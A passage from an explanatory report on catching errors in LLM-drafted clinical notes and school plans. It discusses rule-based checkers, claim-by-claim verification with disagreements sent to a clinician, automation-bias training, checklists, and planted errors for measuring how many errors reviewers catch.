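Combining the judges with a rule-based checker that had the full record caught 97% of the errors. This result probably overstates how well the combination would work in ordinary use. The rules covered patient identity, doses, required tests and reported values, which are largely the kinds of error that Ghafouri introduced. The correct runs also had to pass the same checker before they entered the study, so it could not raise a false alarm on any of them. Still, fixed rules can catch errors that someone has foreseen with little effort. A school could use one to reject any reading goal whose baseline does not match a score in the pupil's file, which would have caught the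 error in Leo's goal.

### Sending disputed claims to a person

Software can also break a draft into separate claims, check each one and rewrite those that seem false. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) examined how often such a system is right. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory, and a smaller model compared each claim in its answers with passages from European treatment guidelines.

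The researchers reviewed all 606 claims that the checker had rejected on the first pass and found that only 284 were real hallucinations. The checker was wrong about 235, and most of the rest came from a different source or an older guideline. The system reduced false content about tenfold overall, but its corrections introduced 35% of the real errors in the final answers. Automatically rewriting rejected claims can therefore add errors to a sound draft.

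One run of the system found 36% to 41% of the real hallucinations, while three runs together found 71% to 80%. But extra runs also give the checker more chances to reject true claims.

One way to limit the damage is to have two models check each claim and to send the claim to a person if they disagree. When Masimov and colleagues had a second model reassess 906 of the checker's decisions, the two models disagreed on 25.8%. A clinician who settled only those disagreements would examine about 234 claims instead of 906, each with the relevant guideline passage beside it, which would be much quicker than checking whole answers.

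Some errors would never reach the clinician, because both models can make the same mistake. In a blind review of 100 claims that the system had accepted, an experienced doctor's judgments gave an estimated error rate of 3.2% (confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). The system would also not flag missing facts, because it checks only the claims in the draft. To catch omissions, it would also have to list the facts in the source and send each one to the clinician unless the models agree that it is in the draft.

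### Training, checklists and test errors

Training is the simplest remedy to introduce, but the physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* did worse when given flawed advice, despite 20 hours of AI training. Training also left room for improvement in the traffic-light trial, where the light helped physicians who had already had AI training.

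Practice with an AI system may teach more than instruction alone. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture about what AI can and can't do, then used a web application with an AI chatbot. Teachers could do a similar exercise with profiles like Nora's, then compare their corrections with the pupil's file. To find out whether the exercise worked, a school would have to train some teachers first, then test everyone on new drafts with planted errors.

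Ghafouri's experiment tested a safety checklist, but only on LLMs. The checklist made a small difference that could be due to chance. A checklist may help people more, since they can forget a step when they are tired or in a hurry.

The research on LLM judges also suggests a way to make a checklist for each draft. Listing the facts appears to be the easier part for software. In consultations that the researchers had invented, LLMs recovered 646 of the 650 facts that the human authors had written down. A tool could therefore list the main facts from a source, and a person could tick off those that appear in the draft. The consultations in the benchmark had about 25 to 33 main facts each, so at five seconds per fact a reviewer would need two to three minutes. This division of labor is untested, and a pupil's file would probably produce a longer list than a single consultation.

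Hospitals and schools could also plant errors in a few drafts during ordinary work, as Yin, Su and Li propose for reviewers who earn a bonus. Reviewers would then learn which errors they had missed. The software would have to restore the correct text before anyone could act on the draft.

Measuring one person's catch rate this way takes many drafts. If a reviewer finds 15 of 30 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be between about 32% and 68%. With one planted error in every 20 drafts, even that estimate would require 600 drafts. A doctor who signs 20 notes a day would reach that number in 30 working days. A teacher with 35 plans a year would need 17 years, so a school district would have to combine results from many teachers.
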